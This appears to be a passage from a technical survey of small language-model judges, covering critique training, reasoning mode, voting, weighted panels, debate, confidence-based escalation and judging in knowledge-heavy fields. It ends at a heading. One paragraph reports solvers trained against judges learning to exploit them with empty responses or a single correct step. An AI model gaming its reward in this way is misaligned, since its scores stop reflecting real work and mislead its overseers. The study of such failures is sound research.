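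On problems from the 2025 AIME competition, imitation training raised the Qwen judge's accuracy from 51.8% to 80.6%. Its critiques barely helped the solver, however, whose accuracy was 14.4% before revising its work and 15.0% after. Tang and colleagues found that the judge often reached the right verdict through shallow or faulty reasoning.

They then used reinforcement learning with this reward:

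reward = (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) + λ × (share of revised solutions that are right)

The second part counts only when the judge correctly rejects a wrong solution. It requires the solver to revise the solution eight times using the critique. This takes a lot of compute, so the researchers set λ to 0 for the first 600 training steps and to 1 for the last 300.

After this training, revising with the critiques raised the Qwen solver's accuracy from 14.4% to 21.2%. Most of the gain came from rewarding correct verdicts, since the solver still reached 19.6% when the researchers kept λ at 0 for all 900 steps.

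The judges also learned to find errors, although their training never used step labels. Since they wrote critiques rather than step numbers, another model read each critique and identified the step where the judge had found an error. The table gives the average balanced F1 that Tang and colleagues measured on ProcessBench.

| Model | Prompted | After RefCritic training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 49.7 | 68.0 |
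| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 68.8 | 77.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 60.2 | – |

Both trained judges beat the prompted model with five times as many parameters. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B already beat that model before any training as a judge, when it also scored slightly higher than the trained Qwen judge. Learning to reason at length therefore improved judging about as much as training on judging did.

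RefCritic training also lengthened the average critique, from about 500 tokens to 3,500 for the Qwen judge and from 3,000 to 8,000 for the DeepSeek judge. Some of the improvement may come from writing more, and the experiment does not separate the effect of length from the other effects of training.

### Checking a solution in both directions

*AgentV-RL* gives the judge a fixed procedure with two passes. In one, the judge works forwards from the problem and checks whether each step follows from the one before. In the other, it starts from the final answer and checks whether that answer meets all the conditions in the problem, which can reveal a missing case. In both passes, the judge makes a plan, checks each item and gives a verdict, and it can run Python code to check calculations. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to do this, first on 15,000 examples and then by reinforcement learning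 on 50,000 more.

In the test, the judge chose the best of 128 candidate solutions to each problem. The table shows how often its choice was correct on MATH and on problems from the 2023 Chinese university entrance exam (Gaokao).

| Judge | MATH | Gaokao |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B with the procedure | 62.2% | 43.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B with the procedure | 68.0% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with the procedure | 79.0% | 57.4% |
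| Qwen3-4B, ordinary reasoning mode | 72.4% | 51.9% |

The paper presents the three sizes as a comparison of untrained models, but its figures for the 4-billion-parameter model are identical to those it reports elsewhere for the trained version. The gap between the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models may therefore reflect training as well as size. Without training, the procedure improved on ordinary reasoning by at most 2.6 points on the Gaokao problems, which would put an untrained 4-billion-parameter judge at about 54%.

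The starting model also matters. The same training applied to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced a judge that scored 60.6% on MATH, 15 points above the untrained Llama but 18 points below the smaller Qwen judge.

The procedure uses 8,349 tokens per solution, compared with 2,560 for ordinary reasoning, and takes almost three times as long. Choosing among 128 solutions therefore takes about a million tokens per problem. Using only the forward or only the backward pass roughly halves the computation, with slightly worse results.

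### What reasoning before the verdict gains and costs

Reasoning mode can improve a small judge without further training. Jayarao and colleagues compared it with several other ways to help Qwen3 judges choose the better of two responses in RewardBench. The table shows accuracy on the mathematics and code questions. The last column gives computation relative to the plain 4-billion-parameter judge.

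| Help given to the judge | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | Computation (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | 65.8% | 77.1% | 1.0 |
| A list of criteria | 51.7% | 63.4% | 78.5% | 1.3 |
| A larger model's answer as a reference | 50.1% | 74.4% | 85.7% | 1.6 |
| Three verdicts combined | 52.1% | 65.7% | 77.8% | 3.0 |
| Seven worked examples | 51.0% | 66.1% | 79.2% | 8.7 |
| Reasoning mode | 70.3% | 86.9% | 96.1% | 2.5 |

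Reasoning mode helped most at every size, and it took much less compute than giving the judge worked examples, which it has to process again for every question. It was also the only method that helped the smallest judge, which stayed at chance level even with a reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Reasoning can be a better use of computation than a larger model. On these questions, the 1.7-billion-parameter judge used 2.9 times as much computation with reasoning mode on. Based on its parameter count, the 4-billion-parameter judge without reasoning would use roughly 2.4 times as much as the smaller judge without reasoning. With reasoning, the smaller judge was 10 points more accurate than the larger one without it, using a little more computation and less than half the memory. The delay may be larger than these figures suggest, since a model can read many tokens at once but has to write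 them one at a time.

Reasoning also made verdicts more consistent. When the researchers swapped the order of the two responses, the 4-billion-parameter judge gave the same verdict on 76% of the mathematics and code questions without reasoning and 96% with it.

On questions about safety, however, reasoning mode added less than half a point for the two smaller judges. A list of criteria worked much better for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, raising its accuracy from 72% to 84%. Jayarao and colleagues suggest that judging safety means applying a specific policy, which a judge has to be told and cannot work out by reasoning.

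Other tests also give mixed results. In SLMJury, most judges did better on mathematics with quick verdicts, because they already had the answer. In *AgentProcessBench*, reasoning mode did not help the newer Qwen3-4B locate first errors. Reasoning seems to help most when a verdict depends on a calculation or inference that the judge can do by writing out the steps.

On ProcessBench, Tang and colleagues report a score of 67.5 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek built by training a Qwen2.5-Math model to reason at length. That is 11 points higher than the score of a process reward model that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K from the same model family. However, the reasoning model has to write a long critique of each solution, while the process reward model only reads the solution.

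### Harder problems, new solvers and new subjects

Trained judges still do worse on harder problems, but the gains from training can carry over to those problems. RefCritic training raised the Qwen judge's balanced F1 by 20 points on GSM8K and by 17 to 18 points on the two Olympiad-level sets. Its training problems came from a large collection that includes competition mathematics, so the Olympiad problems were not a new kind of task. They differed more from the PRM800K judge's training problems, which all came from MATH, but that judge still did much better on Olympiad problems than the same model did with prompting alone.

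It also worked on solutions from new solvers, since a single model wrote the solutions in PRM800K and twelve different models wrote those in ProcessBench. The RefCritic judges helped a stronger solver less. Tang and colleagues used the DeepSeek judge to filter 32 solutions by QwQ-32B to each 2025 AIME problem, then took the most common remaining answer. Accuracy was 1.5 points higher than without the filter, a small difference on a set of 30 problems.

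Judges face a harder test when a solver trains against them, because it can learn to exploit their weaknesses. Gadetsky and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to maximise its scores from a judge trained on the PRM800K human labels. Within 50 rounds, the solver was producing empty or nearly empty responses, which the judge scored highly. The same solver completed its training against their unsupervised judge without this problem. But a different solver, Qwen2.5-7B, eventually learned to exploit the unsupervised judge by writing one correct opening step and stopping. A judge that works well on ordinary solutions may therefore be unsafe as the only source of reward in training.

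Judges trained on mathematics can also help in other subjects. With critiques from the DeepSeek version of RefCritic, the solver's accuracy on programming problems rose from 51.0% to 54.1%. On the science questions in GPQA, filtering raised the accuracy of the most common answer from 61.6% to 65.1%, a gain of about seven questions out of 198.

*AgentV-RL* reports larger gains for its 4-billion-parameter judge, from 57% to 71% on programming and from 40% to 66% on questions that require combining several facts. The judge can run code, so some of the improvement on programming may not come from better reasoning.

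### A new ability or a change of habit?

Many untrained small judges accept nearly everything. Training could make such a judge more accurate just by making it stricter, without improving its ability to tell correct reasoning from incorrect.

This may have happened in *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), where Xu, Lan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems and judge each of its own steps as it went. The model first imitated critiques by GPT-5 and then learned by reinforcement. The table shows its verdicts on its own final answers.

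| Stage | Right answers accepted (TPR) | Wrong answers rejected (TNR) | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 98.8% | 11.4% | 20.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 89.8% | 42.6% | 56.1 |

Balanced F1 almost tripled, but a change in strictness could explain nearly all of it. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates strictness from the ability to discriminate. It assumes that the judge has an internal score for each answer and accepts those above a cutoff, and that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the curves is

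d′ = z(TPR) + z(TNR)

where z converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve. Moving the cutoff changes both rates but leaves d′ the same. For the judge in the table, d′ was 1.05 before reinforcement learning and 1.08 after it. The model also became a better solver over the same period, so its remaining mistakes may have been harder to spot, and d′ could understate its progress as a judge.

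The jump in accuracy that Tang and colleagues saw after imitation may have a similar cause. Their Qwen solver was wrong on about 86% of its attempts at the 2025 AIME problems. If the same share of the test solutions were wrong, a judge that rejected everything would have scored about 86%, higher than the trained judge's 80.6%.

After training on PRM800K, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly located the error in 30% of flawed Omni-MATH solutions, up from 7%, while its acceptance of sound solutions fell only from 88% to 86%. Greater strictness cannot explain this result. The flawed solutions average nearly nine steps, so a judge that rejected every solution and guessed where the error was would be right about one time in eight on the flawed ones, and it would accept none of the sound ones.

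This training improved the judge's ability to locate errors, but the model may already have had some of the knowledge. Results from the unsupervised judge suggest this, since it found more errors and accepted more sound solutions than the model it started from, even though its only training signal came from that model's own probabilities. Results from the INSPECTOR probes, which read a small model's hidden states, suggested something similar.

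Training can also do more than bring out what a model already knows about judging. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, models trained only to check their own work also got better at solving problems, an improvement that a stricter cutoff would not produce.

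## Combining small judges and passing hard cases to larger ones

Several judges can vote on a solution or debate it, and a small judge can pass the cases it is unsure about to a stronger one. With any of these approaches, a second judge is useful only if it is right about some of the solutions the first gets wrong.

### Votes and shared mistakes

Suppose three judges each judge 70% of solutions correctly and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), for a total of 78.4%. If the three judges always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single judge.

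The best small judges seem to be close to the second case. Laddha and colleagues took the five most accurate judges in SLMJury and tried all ten possible panels of three. The best panel (Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus) was 89.61% accurate, 0.06 points above Phi-4 alone, and the worst was 88.82% accurate. The researchers attribute this to shared mistakes. If K judges each have error rate ε, and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then

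variance of the panel's average error = ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

With three judges, the variance falls by two-thirds when ρ is 0 and not at all when ρ is 1.

All five judges belong to the Phi-4 or Qwen3 family, which may make their mistakes more alike. The probable labelling errors in SLMJury may add to this similarity, because they make every competent judge appear wrong about the same solutions.

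### Predicting a panel's accuracy

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, gives a formula that predicts how accurate a panel will be from the accuracy of its members, a, and the correlation between their errors, ρ. It assumes that every member has the same chance p of being right about a given problem, and that p varies between problems:

p ~ Beta(ak, (1 − a)k), where k = 1/ρ − 1

The more p varies, the more often the members fail on the same problems. Liu measured an average correlation of 0.47 between models from different families, 0.52 between models from the same family, and 0.68 between repeated attempts by a single model. The table applies the formula to three judges that are each correct on 70% of solutions.

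| Panel | Error correlation | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judges | 0 | 78.4% |
| Judges from different families | 0.47 | 71.6% |
| Judges from one family | 0.52 | 71.3% |
| One judge asked three times | 0.68 | 70.5% |
| Identical judges | 1 | 70.0% |

At realistic correlations, a vote of three adds less than two points. This estimate is rough because the correlations come from large models solving problems, not small models judging solutions.

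Liu's own panels, which gain more, consist of four large models (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5). Each model solves the problem once without seeing any candidate solution, and the most common answer wins. Wrong answers to an open question can differ, so the right answer can win without a majority. If two members answer 152 to the cosine problem and the others answer 28 and 62, 152 wins with only half the votes. Judges that only label a solution "correct" or "incorrect" lack this advantage, because any two that are wrong about a solution give the same verdict.

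Liu accounts for this with a third quantity, s, the chance that a member who is wrong gives the wrong answer that other members also tend to give. For a panel of M members,

chance that all agree on a wrong answer = s^M × E[(1 − p)^M]

where E is the average over problems. With three members, 70% accuracy and a correlation of 0.47, all three are wrong on about 14% of problems, compared with 2.7% if their errors were independent. If s is 0.5, they agree on the same wrong answer on only 1.8% of problems. For yes-or-no verdicts s is 1, so the figure stays at 14%.

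Across seven benchmarks, Liu's predictions of the four-model panel's accuracy were off by an average of 2.8 points. The largest error was on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, where Liu predicted 53% and the panel scored 43%. The four models agreed on a wrong answer for none of the AIME problems, 0.4% of MATH-500 (a 500-problem subset of MATH) and 3% of the science questions in GPQA. When all four agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500 but 77% on GPQA, so agreement is weaker evidence of a correct answer in science.

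The panel was also better than trained reward models at choosing among 12 solutions to each MATH-500 problem. It chose correctly 96.6% of the time, compared with 95.6% for the best reward model, which has 72 billion parameters, and 92.8% for a 7-billion-parameter process reward model. But such a panel can only help with problems its members can solve, which limits its value for small models.

### Giving better judges more weight

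An ordinary vote counts a weak judge as much as a strong one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) studied 33 judges and reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, whose success rates at choosing solutions differed by up to 37.5 points. Weighting them using known answers raised the success rate by up to 11.2 points over a plain average. However, this took many labeled answers, and results were much worse with only 1% of them.

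Their method, Weaver, estimates each judge's accuracy mainly from how often the judges agree. A simplified version shows how this is possible. Suppose judge i is right with probability aᵢ on sound and flawed solutions alike, and the judges err independently. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2aᵢ − 1)(2aⱼ − 1)

If judges A and B agree on 66% of solutions, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 54%, the right-hand side is 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08 for the three pairs. If all three judges do better than chance, these values imply, without any labeled solutions, that A is right 90% of the time, B 70% and C 60%. The best weight for a judge with accuracy a is ln[a / (1 − a)], which is 2.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.4 for C, so A outvotes the other two combined.

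Weaver allows a judge's accuracy to differ between sound and flawed solutions. It converts all scores to yes-or-no votes, discards the least reliable judges, and uses a few labelled examples to estimate what share of solutions are correct. With Llama-3.3-70B as the solver, Weaver chose a correct solution 87.7% of the time on average, about the same accuracy as OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini.

Many of the judges in this panel were large, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues also trained a 400-million-parameter model to reproduce Weaver's scores. The small model kept 98.7% of the panel's accuracy and cut the computation spent on judging by up to 99.97%, so a very small judge can replace a panel once the panel has produced its training data.

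The method's weak point is its assumption that judges err independently. Suppose B and C are copies of one judge that is right 70% of the time. They always agree with each other, and each agrees with A on 66% of solutions. The same calculation would put the accuracy of B and C at 100% and that of A at only 66%. Judges that share mistakes look more reliable than they are, a particular risk when several models come from one family.

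### When more judges accept more wrong answers

A majority vote amplifies whichever verdict most judges would give. If three-quarters of the available judges would accept a wrong solution, one randomly chosen judge accepts it 75% of the time, and a majority vote of nine accepts it 95% of the time. If only a quarter would accept it, a vote of nine accepts it 5% of the time.

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) measured this effect with eight of the judges that Saad-Falcon and colleagues had used, picking one at random for each vote. On MATH-500, going from one vote to nine raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. The share of correct answers accepted also rose, from 93.1% to 95.5%. On GPQA, nine votes let through a quarter fewer wrong answers than one vote did.

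Whether extra votes help a filter depends on the balance between these two changes. Let T₁ and F₁ be the shares of correct and wrong solutions that one vote accepts, and T_k and F_k the shares that a majority of k votes accepts. Iyengar proves that, when there are many candidates to choose from, extra votes lower the share of accepted solutions that are correct if

F_k / F₁ > T_k / T₁

On MATH-500 the ratios were 1.052 and 1.026, so the condition held overall, though not for every problem. Nine votes changed the share of problems with a correct final choice by only −0.3 to +0.1 points, whereas on GPQA they added 4.8 points when there were 64 candidates. The extra votes on MATH-500 therefore wasted computation but did little harm.

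Majority voting could do more damage with weak judges. Most small judges in JudgeBoard accepted more than half of the wrong MATH answers. If three independent judges each caught 40% of wrong answers, a majority vote would catch only 35%. Rejecting a solution when at least one judge objects would catch 78%, but if each judge accepts 95% of sound solutions, this rule would accept only 86% of them. For lenient judges, the number of objections needed to reject a solution can matter more than the number of judges.

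### Why debate helps in one benchmark and hurts in another

In a debate, judges read one another's reasons before the final vote. The two main benchmarks of small judges report opposite results for debate. Bi and colleagues ran several copies of one model with different instructions, such as to act as a "deductive reasoner" or a "robust reasoner". Each copy judged an answer and explained its verdict, read the other explanations, and could then change its verdict before the majority decided. The table shows accuracy on MATH answers for a single judge and then for the debate.

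| Model | Algebra | Number theory | Counting and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 66.8% → 77.9% | 69.2% → 93.9% | 71.1% → 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% → 76.3% | 63.1% → 90.0% | 66.7% → 88.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.2% → 76.3% | 73.8% → 90.0% | 74.4% → 84.4% |
| Gemma3-12B | 67.4% → 70.0% | 79.2% → 72.3% | 76.1% → 71.7% |
| Gemma3-4B | 65.3% → 64.2% | 74.6% → 72.3% | 74.4% → 79.4% |
| Phi-4 | 67.4% → 64.2% | 70.8% → 66.9% | 70.6% → 72.8% |

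The number theory set has only 63 wrong answers, but the gain for Qwen3-14B is too large to be chance. It caught 23 of the wrong answers alone and 55 after debate.

Voting cannot explain this gain. If three copies each caught 37% of the wrong answers independently, a majority vote would catch about 30%. Even if one objection always persuaded the other two copies, they would catch about 74%, still short of the debate's 87%. The copies must have found new errors during the discussion, perhaps only because they looked at each answer again. Comparing the debate with a single judge that checks its own verdict several times would show how much the exchange of views adds.

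Debate also takes a lot of computation. Qwen3-14B with debate did as well as Qwen3-30B-A3B alone on algebra and slightly better on the other two topics. But the larger model activates only about 3 billion parameters per token, so three copies of the 14-billion-parameter model need about 14 times as much computation per token in every round. The copies can share one set of parameters, however, so they need about half as much memory as the larger model.

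Laddha and colleagues used a procedure called Reflect-Critique-Refine, in which three judges give verdicts and then criticise and revise them for up to five rounds. The debate ends when the judges agree, and if they still disagree after the last round, the majority verdict is used. In five of the seven main tests, the judges were copies of one model run with different amounts of randomness. In the other two, they were different models.

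| Judges | Best member alone | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, three copies | 87.8% | 87.0% |
| Phi-4-mini, three copies | 87.6% | 86.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, three copies | 79.9% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, three copies | 76.4% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, three copies | 65.5% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-1.7B | 87.8% | 84.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B | 86.0% | 83.9% |

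Debate lowered accuracy every time. The two mixed panels did slightly better than their average member but worse than their best one, so someone who knew which judge was best would have done better to use it alone.

Debate raised Qwen3-4B's score by 16 points on number theory in JudgeBoard but lowered it by about 1 point in SLMJury. The biggest difference between the studies is probably that SLMJury always gave judges a reference answer, while JudgeBoard gave them none. In JudgeBoard, one copy of the model could therefore point out a false step that the others had missed, and they could check the objection. A judge in SLMJury that had already compared the two answers correctly had little to gain from debate, but another judge could still persuade it to switch to a wrong verdict. Laddha and colleagues describe confident wrong verdicts spreading in this way.

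The missing reference answer cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemma3-12B and Phi-4 lost accuracy on some topics without one. Bi and colleagues suggest that these models are more sensitive to the wording of the debate prompts. Starting accuracy matters too, since a judge who is right 88% of the time has fewer mistakes to correct than one who is right 69% of the time. But Llama-3.2-1B started at 65.5% and still got worse, so a judge needs to be able to recognise a good objection as well as have room to improve. Running the same debate procedure with and without the reference answer would help separate these explanations.

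### A cheap judge that reports its confidence

Voting and debate run every judge on every solution. Escalation avoids this, but it needs a cheap judge whose confidence helps predict whether its verdict is correct. *JEV-as-a-Judge* tests this with Jev, the commercial decision-only judge mentioned earlier, using the probability Jev assigns to its verdict as its confidence.

The stronger judge is GPT-6 Astra, set to a low level of reasoning. It costs about $12.18 per thousand judgments and typically takes 1.9 seconds per judgment. Jev costs $0.044 per thousand and takes 0.15 seconds. The table shows their difference in accuracy.

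| What the judge has to assess | Jev's accuracy minus GPT-6's |
|---|---|
| Which of two ordinary responses is better | 0.0 points |
| Whether supplied evidence supports an answer | −1.1 |
| Whether a final answer matches a reference | −2.7 |
| Expert knowledge | −7.0 |
| Code | −12.9 |
| Mathematics | −14.3 |
| Logic puzzles | −27.6 |

Jev nearly matches GPT-6 when the judge can reach a verdict just by reading the text, but falls behind when the judge has to work something out. Both patterns appear within programming. When one of two programs contains a visible bug, both judges choose correctly at least 99% of the time. On programming problems where the judge has to trace what the code does, Jev trails GPT-6 by 21 points. This fits the earlier evidence that small judges are good at comparing answers but poor at checking reasoning.

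Jev's confidence is a fairly good guide to which items are worth passing to GPT-6. On the 3,744 items where Jev's confidence was at least 0.9, it was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-6 94.4%. On the other 1,106 items, Jev was right 67.7% of the time and GPT-6 75.0%.

### The escalation rule

For pairs of responses, the researchers used this procedure:

1. Jev judges the pair twice, with response A shown first and then with response B shown first.
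2. The two probabilities that A is better are averaged. If Jev gives A 0.95 in one order and 0.85 in the other, the average is 0.90.
3. If the average for either response reaches a threshold, Jev's verdict stands.
4. Otherwise GPT-6 judges the pair without seeing Jev's verdict, and its decision is final.

They set the threshold at 0.9, the lowest value that kept accuracy within two points of GPT-6's on 96 labelled pairs. They then applied it to 1,610 new pairs from RewardBench and the harder JudgeBench.

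| Pairs | Jev alone | Jev with escalation | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Fee compared with GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| Both (1,610) | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31% | 41% |

Overall, escalation was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. The combination can beat the stronger judge because the two make different mistakes, and 85% of Jev's errors were in the pairs it escalated.

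The overall result depends heavily on the mix of tasks, since RewardBench supplied 83% of the pairs. On JudgeBench, which is closer to judging multi-step work, escalation saved only a third of the fee and was slightly less accurate than GPT-6. Faulty labels may also account for some of the lead on RewardBench. People who reviewed 400 sampled RewardBench pairs without seeing the labels sided with GPT-6 on 17 of the 29 disagreements and with Jev on 5.

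The saving is also measured against GPT-6, which is expensive. It would be smaller against the best-value alternative, the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost half as much as GPT-6 and was 1.1 points more accurate across the main public tests.

### Setting the threshold on new tasks

A threshold chosen on one mixture of tasks can fail on another. With GPT-5.6 as the stronger judge, the researchers used the same 96 pairs to choose a threshold of 0.7. This threshold worked on RewardBench but lowered accuracy by 4.8 points on JudgeBench, which had supplied only 32 of the 96 pairs.

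They therefore adopted a stricter rule. Let d be the average difference in accuracy between escalation and the stronger judge on n labelled pairs, and s the standard deviation of that difference. A threshold qualifies only if

d − 1.645 × s / √n ≥ −0.02

The stricter rule requires even a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within two points. In simulations with about 100 labels, it cut the chance of losing more than two points from about 45% to about 5%.

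The researchers then tested the whole procedure on two new sets of pairs where Jev is weak. One covers mathematics, science, programming, exam questions and following instructions, and the other consists of more JudgeBench pairs. They used 100 labelled pairs from each set to choose a separate threshold for it, and the two thresholds were 0.95 and 0.99. On the remaining 570 pairs, Jev alone scored 76.1%, while escalation and GPT-6 alone both scored 90.2%.

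To achieve this, Jev had to escalate 74% of the pairs, so escalation saved only a quarter of the fee and almost no time. Keeping the threshold at 0.9 would have cut the fee to 62% of GPT-6's and lost half a point of accuracy. Escalation can protect accuracy when the cheap judge is weak, but it saves little in that case.

### Where confidence fails

Escalating only low-confidence verdicts to a larger judge cannot catch mistakes that the small judge makes with confidence. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, these mistakes were most common when the wrong answer was more elaborately written than the right one. Among Jev's verdicts with at least 0.9 confidence, 7.9% were wrong on such pairs, compared with 1.5% when the right answer was the more elaborate one. A confidence threshold of 0.99 avoided any loss of accuracy on pairs with a more elaborate wrong answer, but it required escalating 76% of them.

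When Jev judged 200 long, general responses without a reference, its confidence did not distinguish its right verdicts from its wrong ones (AUROC 0.498). It agreed with human labels of factual errors 53.5% of the time, close to guessing, but its average confidence was 0.91. GPT-5.4 agreed with the labels only 56% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.96, so passing these cases to this stronger judge would hardly have helped. These responses were not multi-step solutions, but the result is a reason to test a judge's confidence before relying on it for reference-free judging.

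Escalation also cannot correct mistakes that both judges make. GPT-6 misjudged 15 of the 75 JudgeBench pairs that Jev got wrong. A stronger judge from another family might share fewer errors, though the study does not test this directly.

### Whether the first judge can be small

TypeSafe, Jev's developer, has not published Jev's size, so its results cannot be credited to a small model. The study's appendix gives better evidence because it reports results for 21 decision-only models with downloadable weights on the same judgments. The table shows some of these models, with their accuracy on the main public tests combined and on JudgeBench alone.

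| Model | Parameters | Combined | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider v1.1 | 27B | 89.0% | 82.6% |
| Eikos | 27B | 89.0% | 78.6% |
| Jev | Not published | 88.3% | 78.6% |
| Decider chat | 31B | 87.7% | 81.7% |
| Surogate Rune | 26B, about 4B active | 83.7% | 78.6% |
| Cygnet | 12B | 83.7% | 65.4% |
| CLM-v0.1 | 8B | 68.5% | 52.9% |

Six of the models, all with 27 or 31 billion parameters, matched Jev to within sampling error. The 12-billion-parameter model was 4.6 points behind overall and 13 points behind on JudgeBench, and the 8-billion-parameter model was near chance on JudgeBench. These models differ in training as well as size. Qwen3.8-27B scored 83.5%, and nine models built by training it to make decisions scored between 85.2% and 89.0%. A better-trained small model might therefore close some of the gap.

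The researchers tested escalation with a different model, Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that scores each response separately. They used the difference between the two responses' scores as a measure of its confidence and passed uncertain pairs to GPT-6. On RewardBench, this combination was 2.8 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 22% as much. On JudgeBench, it was 6.7 points less accurate, because the reward model was too often confident and wrong. A small judge can save most of the cost on ordinary comparisons, but on harder reasoning it needs a higher confidence threshold, which removes much of the saving.

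## Small judges in medicine, law, science and other knowledge-intensive fields

Most of the evidence so far comes from mathematics, where a judge can often find an error by working through the problem. In medicine, law and much of science, a solution can also fail because it relies on a false factual claim. If the judge doesn't know the correct fact, working through the problem may not reveal the error.

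### Missing facts and missing inferences

Suppose a model has to decide whether a hospital patient can take Tazocin, a brand of antibiotic, and reasons as follows:

1. The patient once had a life-threatening allergic reaction to penicillin, so she must not take any drug that contains a penicillin.
2. Tazocin does not contain a penicillin.
3. Her allergy therefore does not rule out Tazocin.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, but step 2 is false. Tazocin contains piperacillin, a penicillin, so this advice could kill the patient.

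A judge that doesn't know what Tazocin contains is unlikely to find this error by reasoning for longer. The steps don't contradict one another, and the brand name doesn't indicate the drug's ingredients. In the cosine problem, a judge that didn't know the right formula could still test the wrong one on 30°, but it has no similar way to test a claim about what a drug contains. If step 2 had correctly stated that Tazocin contains a penicillin and step 3 had still approved it, the judge could have caught the error without knowing any pharmacology.

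The two kinds of error overlap. A judge that doesn't know piperacillin is a penicillin might infer it from the ending of the drug's name. Reasoning can combine facts the judge knows, and writing them out may help it recall others, but reasoning cannot supply a fact that the judge never learned and cannot infer.

Small models can store fewer facts than large ones. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies and found that the models could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 16 billion bits, and one with 70 billion could hold about 140 billion. Specialist work often depends on rare facts, which are probably the most likely to be missing because models see them less often in training.

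*Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) describes a factual error in which a small model attributed a medical condition to the gene GNAS, while the reference answer named EXT1 and EXT2. The judge had the reference answer and scored the response 0. Without the reference, the judge would have needed to know which genes cause the condition.

### Results on knowledge questions

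Lu and colleagues tested models as solvers and judges, and found that using a verifier improved answers less on knowledge questions than on grade-school and competition mathematics, sudoku and a type of logic puzzle. The four sets of knowledge questions were GPQA, the science and social science parts of an exam collection called MMLU, and a set of common-sense questions. They explain this by saying that checking an answer to a knowledge question takes essentially the same knowledge as answering it.

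Missing knowledge may not be the whole explanation. Matrix multiplication requires no specialist facts but fell into the same group as the knowledge questions, probably because the judge has no easy way to check the product. The four knowledge sets are also multiple-choice, so the judge and the solver are more likely to choose the same wrong answer. Suppose both are right 60% of the time, they err independently, and the judge accepts only answers that match its own. If two wrong answers match 5% of the time, 98% of the accepted answers are correct. If they match a third of the time, as they would with random choices among three wrong options, 87% are correct.

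Question difficulty also matters. As noted earlier, better solvers were better judges of medium-difficulty questions, but not of hard ones. A judge with enough knowledge can still be useful in these subjects. Zhou and colleagues drew their college-level questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Filtering answers with a judge closed 40–50% of the accuracy gap between weaker and stronger solvers on these questions, a larger share than in most of the other comparisons.

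JudgeBoard shows that judges have a harder time catching wrong answers in science than in mathematics. The table gives the share of wrong answers each judge caught without a reference answer. The GPQA column combines biology, chemistry and physics.

| Judge | GSM8K (68 wrong answers) | ARC-Challenge (28) | GPQA (207) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 46% | 14% | 8% |
| Gemma3-4B | 62% | 7% | 19% |
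| Qwen3-4B | 84% | 32% | 11% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84% | 46% | 9% |
| Gemma3-12B | 85% | 36% | 19% |
| Qwen3-14B | 85% | 54% | 14% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 84% | 32% | 2% |
| Gemma3-27B | 85% | 43% | 6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 87% | 21% | under 1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 50% | 6% |

Judges that caught about 85% of the wrong answers on GSM8K, a school-level mathematics test, caught only 21–54% of those on ARC-Challenge, a science test also at school level. The science figures are rough because there were only 28 wrong answers, so each one counts for almost 4 percentage points.

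On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, larger judges had no advantage. Llama-3.3-70B caught one of the 207 wrong answers, while Gemma3-4B caught about 40. But Gemma3-4B also rejected about a sixth of the correct answers, so its balanced accuracy was only 52%. Qwen3-14B had the highest balanced accuracy, about 57%, which is still close to the 50% expected from guessing. Bi and colleagues do not give GPQA results for Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-32B, their two best judges on MATH, which might have done better. GPQA questions also require calculation and inference, so these failures can't all be due to missing facts.

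### Judges compared with experts

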